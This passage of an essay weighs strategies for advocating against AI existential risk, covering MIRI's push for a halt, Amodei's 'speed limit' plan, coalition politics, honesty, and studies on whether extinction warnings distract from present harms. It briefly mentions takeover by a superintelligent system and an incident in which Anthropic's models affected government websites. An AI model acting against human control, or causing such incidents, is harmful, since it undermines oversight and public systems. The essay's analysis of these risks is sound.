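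He thinks the same could happen with AI. If progress slowed and the danger no longer seemed near, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave, and the advocates who had frightened them would lose credibility. Others might hear how powerful AI could become, decide that the chance of a much longer life was worth the risk, and try to build it faster. Bostrom's timing models support this last worry, because someone who counts only people alive today can rationally accept a high risk of extinction in return for an end to ageing.

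The danger to people alive today is usually enough to justify work on preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation suggests that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies a great deal of spending. The far future matters more to the case for a refuge that would save only a few people, or for a long delay to a technology that might cure the sick. If an advocate argues for such a delay without mentioning future generations, her audience may have good reason to reject it.

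### A halt, or the means to slow down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned for over two decades that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In early 2024, it announced that it would try to persuade policymakers and the public to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. Its president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. As MIRI (2025) summarises their case, the default outcome is lethal, but nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. MIRI has since drafted a sample treaty. Of the policies it compared, only a global halt did not carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe, according to *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026).

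MIRI chose to be blunt, although well-meaning people had advised it to build up status and avoid seeming weird. In its communications strategy, MIRI replies that many other organisations already do this, and that some of their staff agree with MIRI in private but water down the message in public. It also thinks audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and recognise manipulation. In its account of its 2024 strategy, MIRI says candour may also help bring ideas into the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider respectable enough to discuss.

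By the end of 2025, MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but saw promising signs. One was that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. The book may have contributed to this, but so may rapid AI progress and warnings from people who build AI. More coverage also doesn't mean a treaty is any closer.

Employees of the leading AI companies ran a more moderate campaign. On 28 July 2026, they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask it to slow anything yet. The case for acting early, as Zvi Mowshowitz puts it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,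 is that companies and governments that haven't prepared to slow down together may be unable to do so when they need to, or may have to use much worse methods.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is, and about when to slow it down, can all sign a statement like this. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, but a company can support the tools and never agree that it is time to use them.

Under maxipok, the better demand depends on the size of the danger as well as on politics. If extinction is almost certain without a halt, as MIRI believes, a moderate law that governments would readily pass achieves little, and a small chance of a halt is worth a great deal. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks careful testing would halve it has more reason to ask for testing.

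Talk of a halt may make a short delay look modest, or it may let opponents dismiss both as panic. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House advisers had lost patience with AI leaders who kept warning of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno complained of "panic-inducing commentary" in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a halt. So moderate demands do not protect an advocate from backlash if the reasons for them sound extreme. A few politicians' complaints can't show how large the backlash is, though, and some of these politicians were also angry with the companies for other reasons.

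### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader control of the pace of development. The speed limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Also on 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

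Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty, and that people can build it safely. A strict follower of maxipok could accept the first reason, because a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, but would give the lost benefits very little weight, since Bostrom's astronomical waste argument implies that even a delay of many years is worth accepting for a slightly safer future. So Amodei's position makes most sense for someone who also cares about near-term goods, or who expects a pause to increase existential risk.

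The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, will wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends, and links the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

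We would expect the gap between 14 days and 60 if the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But if the others race, a company that slows down loses customers and influence, and if the others slow down, it can gain by racing. A law that applied to everyone would remove this temptation, at least within one country.

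David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small company with many custom models cannot. A $5 million assessment, for example, would be trivial for a company that earns $10 billion a year but ruinous for one that earns $10 million.

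The objection is a good one against a law that covers every model, but weaker against one limited to companies that spend enormous sums on training, because most start-ups would be exempt. That exemption would also leave out smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous, so Congress would have to give up some protection to preserve more competition.

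Amodei's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's earlier essay of September 2026, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, particularly when the person proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. The November plan partly meets this objection because it would make the limits law. The plan would meet the objection better if independent officials, rather than the companies, set the thresholds.

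The three campaigns ask people to give up different things.

| Campaign | Main demand | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A worldwide halt to frontier AI development | Any cures and economic growth that more capable AI would have brought during the halt; the companies' main business; each country's hope of getting ahead of its rivals |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools to slow AI if it becomes necessary | At first, little more than public money and officials' time; later, faster progress, if governments use the tools |
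| Amodei | Audits, waiting periods and power to block training or releases | Weeks or months of progress with each new model; the companies' freedom to train and release models without permission; perhaps some competition from smaller firms |

These losses would affect some people more than others. A patient with an incurable disease may lose much more from a ten-year halt than a healthy 20-year-old. A start-up could close because of a rule that barely affects its largest competitor. Under maxipok, such losses count against a proposal only if they change existential risk, but the people who would bear them are entitled to know what the advocate is asking of them.

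By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new law. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

### Allies who work on present harms

Advocates could seek support from people who worry about what AI is doing now. Bostrom hoped in 2013 that the peace, environmental, human-rights and global justice movements would increasingly take up existential risk. Advocates had many potential allies in 2026. Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that Democrats should campaign on data centres and on protecting workers and children. Some laws would serve both groups. For example, a rule requiring testing before release might catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as a model that helps people make a virus.

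An alliance with child-safety groups, for example, can bring votes that a warning about extinction would not, and its members can point to harm that has already happened. But the allies may have to choose between their aims when a bill is close to passing. Child-safety groups might accept a law without controls on frontier training, and groups worried about extinction might accept one that does nothing for children. Working closely with one political party can also make the other hostile to the whole subject, which is dangerous for a cause that needs laws to survive a change of government.

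A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 shows how the aims can conflict. It included federal preemption, under which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Someone concerned only with existential risk might accept preemption in exchange for a national law aimed at catastrophes, while campaigners on present harms could lose state laws they had spent years winning. The bill also defined a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths, which drew criticism, although laws in California and elsewhere also define AI catastrophes by the number of deaths. An Anthropic official later withdrew parts of the bill. Curi reports that the company opposes preemption unless rigorous federal rules are in place.

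Crary's objection to pursuing land reform for the sake of stability applies here. If advocates support workers or children only as a means of reducing existential risk, they have reason to leave as soon as they find a quicker way to reduce it. Their allies will expect this and may refuse to rely on them. An alliance is more likely to last if its members openly agree on the particular laws they all want and admit that they want them for different reasons. Separate campaigns are better where the members' demands conflict.

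### Persuading people honestly

Maxipok contains no rule against misleading people. If only existential risk mattered, an advocate should stress whatever persuades, and lie whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected damage from being found out. But Bostrom allows for other moral ends, and the side constraints that Greaves and MacAskill defend could include one against deceit.

An honest advocate can choose which of her reasons to give. If she cares most about future generations, she can tell a senator that a pandemic might kill his constituents, because this is true and she wants to prevent those deaths too. Nanda isn't hiding anything when he leaves out the far future, since it isn't his main reason for working on AI. Alexander thinks philosophers who are motivated by longtermism should say so. The advocate is being dishonest if she quotes a risk of 50% when she believes it is 5%,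 or if she presents a bill as a child-safety measure while hiding that she designed it to slow AI down. A good test is whether the senator would feel tricked if he later learned all her reasons.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is honest because its authors believe it. A campaigner who puts the risk at 10% could not honestly repeat it, even if it were her most effective message. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% also shouldn't call it remote to sound reasonable. MIRI's complaint about people who water down their views is fair when those people misstate what they believe, but not when they sincerely support a smaller step.

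Deceiving voters also takes a decision away from them. If they accept slower medical progress because an advocate has exaggerated the danger, they haven't agreed to the sacrifice they are actually making. This is wrong even if nobody discovers the exaggeration, and it matters most when the advocate is asking voters to give up a great deal.

Trust is another reason for honesty, and a strict follower of maxipok can accept it. Nobody can safely check a warning of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, so listeners have to rely partly on the person who gives it. If she exaggerates once, they may ignore her next warning even if it is accurate. Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites, and one official told Curi that the company had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic informed US officials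 on 8 October and says it did so once its reviews were complete. Whatever the reason for the delay, it made the company's advice on safety law harder to accept.

Honesty doesn't guarantee trust, because people who already suspect a company's motives may treat even a sincere warning as marketing. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated". If trust were the only reason to be honest, a lie that nobody would ever discover would be acceptable. But advocates are bad at judging which lies will stay hidden, especially when they think the whole future is at stake, so even a strict follower of maxipok does better with a firm rule against lying than by deciding case by case.

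### What rivals can agree on

However much the future is worth, maxipok is probably easier for people with different values to agree on than a particular positive future. The governments of the United States, China and Russia have very different ideas of a good society, but none of them wants to be destroyed in a catastrophe. They might therefore agree not to do things that could end the world, while a treaty about which values or institutions should last would probably fail. Advocating a particular positive future also looks more like trying to gain power over everyone else than advocating maxipok does.

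Current diplomacy offers some support for this. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the single principle that humans must always control AI. MIRI has compiled Chinese statements since 2017 that it considers evidence of willingness to take part in global AI governance. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

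People can agree that a catastrophe would be bad and still disagree about who should give up what to prevent it. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Even if American officials see those controls as a safeguard, Chinese officials may see this arrangement as a way to keep China behind. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating may race even though it fears extinction.

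Maxipok also covers more than extinction. Whether a surviving civilisation counts as a flawed realisation depends on a judgement about value, and rival governments could each regard permanent rule by the other as an existential catastrophe. The principle that humans must control AI does not specify which humans should control it. Rivals can therefore agree much more easily on preventing extinction than on everything maxipok requires.

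Some positive aims may be nearly as easy to share. Countries that disagree about the ideal society can still want to avoid war and keep their future choices open, as MacAskill's idea of viatopia suggests. They may also have to discuss such aims sooner than they would like, because an agreement to prevent AI catastrophes might need inspectors, limits on computing power and an authority that can punish violations. Without adequate safeguards, an authority that strong could become a permanent dictatorship, as Bostrom recognises. So even governments that wanted only to prevent extinction would have to decide who controls the inspectors, how long their powers last and how a country could challenge them.

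## Whether talk of existential risk crowds out concern for present harms

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage even when they change no law, because they draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that focusing on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

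The *Nature* editorial also argued that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Yet Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned, like the critics, that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems.

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk causes present harms to get less attention or money than they otherwise would. Suppose newspapers ran 80 stories a month about AI's present harms before the warnings about existential risk and 100 afterwards. If the release of ChatGPT would have raised the number to 120 without the warnings, then the warnings reduced coverage by 20 stories a month. If it would have raised the number only to 90, the warnings added 10.

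Warnings about existential risk could affect public concern, media coverage, research money or political time, and an effect on one wouldn't prove an effect on the others. For example, people may stay as worried as ever about deepfakes while a parliamentary committee spends its limited time on superintelligence.

### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

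The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks and immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will seem to succeed by luck, so the p-values are corrected for this. A value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a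 real effect.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
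| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and most of the results for immediate harms also show slight increases. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment, but the June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible. The June experiment also differed from the May one in that it included no Britons and each person rated every statement rather than one of each kind.

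In June, people in every group thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. That rating would be strange from anyone picturing human extinction, which suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor measure of how bad people think a catastrophe would be.

A rating scale also lets people give every problem a high score, while an editor has to choose which problems go on the front page. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank the risks and offered them a petition to sign. Both come closer to a real choice, but the main analysis uses the ratings. They also measured opinions just after people read five headlines, while the critics worry about years of coverage. By 2024, even the control group had been exposed to a year of such coverage.

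The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They can't show how talk of extinction affects news agendas, budgets or parliamentary timetables. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying only that debate about the long term does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

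### Which messages move people

Other studies also find that a short message can change people's beliefs about extinction. One advocacy group showed 500 American and Dutch adults an article or a video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and the videos had the larger effect. The study had no control group and questioned the same people before and after, so some of them may have given the answer they thought the advocacy group wanted. Noah Wilson reports a pilot study in which 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article.

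Getting people to act seems harder. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well. Those about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

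This method only ranks the messages. The existential messages might still move many people, and the results don't show whether hearing one would make a message about jobs less effective. Three messages are also too few to judge a theme, since a single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups, and they hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce extreme risks.

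Still, if present harms hold people's attention so much more easily than extinction does, warnings about extinction are unlikely to have crowded out concern for them. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the well-publicised extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

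### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a limited amount of worry, so a new fear pushes out an old one. The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test this idea, because a huge new threat arrived suddenly while climate change remained as serious as before.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, while 33% thought Covid-19 was the bigger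 threat.

But people talked about climate change much less. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found an even larger drop on Facebook in the United States. Links about climate change made up 0.25% of all shared links on a typical day before late March 2020 and 0.05% afterwards. The number of climate links also fell, so the cause was not just an increase in posts about the virus. Sharing recovered for a while that autumn, during record wildfires.

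In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that as attention to Covid-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not fall. They suggest that people have a finite pool of attention rather than a finite pool of worry. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

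If AI follows the same pattern, people can go on worrying about biased algorithms while they read, share and discuss fewer stories about them. In that case, Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of the distraction claim that was least likely to be true, the part about worry. The pattern also counts against Bostrom's suggestion that advocates move "fear tokens" from smaller risks to existential ones. If the total amount of worry isn't fixed, an advocate who frightens people about engineered viruses will probably leave them just as afraid of earthquakes.

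The comparison with Covid-19 has limits. The pandemic closed schools and killed people's relatives, so it took far more attention than any open letter about superintelligence could. AI extinction risk and AI bias are also more closely related than Covid-19 and climate change, so a reader drawn in by extinction risk may go on to read about bias.

### Coverage, money and political time

Little systematic evidence exists on how existential-risk warnings affected news coverage, research funding or legislation. Most of the available evidence consists of trends and examples from 2023 and 2024.

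Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards. It estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias and well-known critics of AI companies. For most topics the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about copyright seemed to fall, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise. The estimates are reliable only if nothing else drove interest in both existential risk and these topics, which is unlikely in a year when AI was constantly in the news. Search data also don't measure what journalists covered.

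Groups that work on AI's present harms continued to receive grants after the best-known extinction warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, a few months after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These are only a handful of grants, and nobody knows how large they would have been without the warnings. Much of the money for AI safety also comes from funders whose main alternatives are causes such as malaria nets and farm animal welfare, so it may displace spending on problems unrelated to AI.

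The record on legislation is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as evidence that politicians haven't neglected present harms. It does support that conclusion, but legislators still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and we can't know how they would otherwise have used that time.

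The critics have a better example in the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth was on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. That division of labour may be sensible, but only if ministers give those processes enough time.

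Swoboda and colleagues also examine each step by which the warnings are supposed to distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Their conclusion that the distraction claim is largely unsupported is fair, though one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. So few people have looked for evidence of distraction that its absence is not strong evidence against the claim. Researchers could learn more by counting hearings, news stories and grants over several years in countries where the warnings received very different amounts of publicity.

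### Whether a distraction would be a mistake

Covid-19 took attention away from climate change in the spring of 2020, and few people would call that a mistake. Whether a distraction is a mistake depends on how serious the new danger is. Someone who puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 10% will accept some loss of attention to other problems, while someone who thinks there is no real chance will consider any time spent on that risk a waste, even if it takes nothing away from other problems.

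The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks critics set too high a standard of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because sending home someone who is having one is a much worse mistake.

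Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight, though a limit of one in 10 million per century is much stricter than the same limit for each new model.

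Price accepts that the rule could forbid almost anything if people applied it to tiny probabilities, but he points out that many leading AI researchers think the danger is far from tiny. He therefore says it was little short of reckless for *Nature* to dismiss their warnings as "fearmongering narratives".

The argument gives a good reason not to ignore existential risk. It doesn't show how much time or money the risk deserves, or that attention to it takes nothing away from work on present harms. Price recognises that time and money are finite. He recommends studying both kinds of harm together, partly because rules that governments make now will limit what they can do later.

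### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

People who make the distraction claim usually assume that present harms and existential risks are different problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that some present harms could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. She calls a risk "decisive" if it would come from a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk would come from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

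She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. The distrusted governments cannot restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

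The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over several decades, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules, and the system became fragile. An accident may frighten governments into banning a dangerous technology, but a slow loss of resilience may produce no such accident until it is too late. She suggests that regulators need something like the stress tests central banks now use to estimate how well banks would cope with a sudden shock.

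The scenario's weak point is the assumption that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed and people have recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are so closely connected that a crisis in one region quickly spreads to others. This makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Without that explanation, the scenario is a global catastrophe that humanity might survive. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading, on which accumulative risk is catastrophic but not existential.

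Bostrom's definition doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be sudden, so someone who follows maxipok should take accumulative risks seriously. But they would rank present harms by how much they weaken society's ability to survive a shock. Protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers might be a high priority, and correcting a program that unfairly rejects some job applicants a very low one, even though the correction would matter a great deal to the applicants. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications, so her argument can't make every campaign against present harms an existential priority.

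### When one measure serves both aims

Some laws help against both present harms and existential risks. In 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A law against such agreements would protect an engineer who warned regulators that a model treated loan applicants unfairly, as well as one who warned them that it could help someone design a virus.

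Other measures compete because they apply to different systems. The California bill that Newsom vetoed covered the largest models, and he objected that smaller, specialised ones could do as much harm or more. Swoboda and colleagues mention another conflict, since removing biased and abusive material from training data may reduce present harms but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Even Kasirzadeh's two kinds of existential risk need different institutions, both of which would require money and skilled staff. She recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of specialised regulators for accumulative ones.

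Suppose a legislative committee has time for two AI bills. Members who worry about extinction and members who worry about bias might agree that the first should protect whistleblowers, but disagree about whether the second should cover deepfakes or the training of very large models. If public alarm leads the legislature to spend more time on AI, the committee may be able to pass all three bills.

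The two sides conflict most directly when one trades away protections the other wants, for instance by accepting federal preemption of state laws in exchange for a law against AI catastrophes. That could happen even if the public cared about present harms as much as ever.
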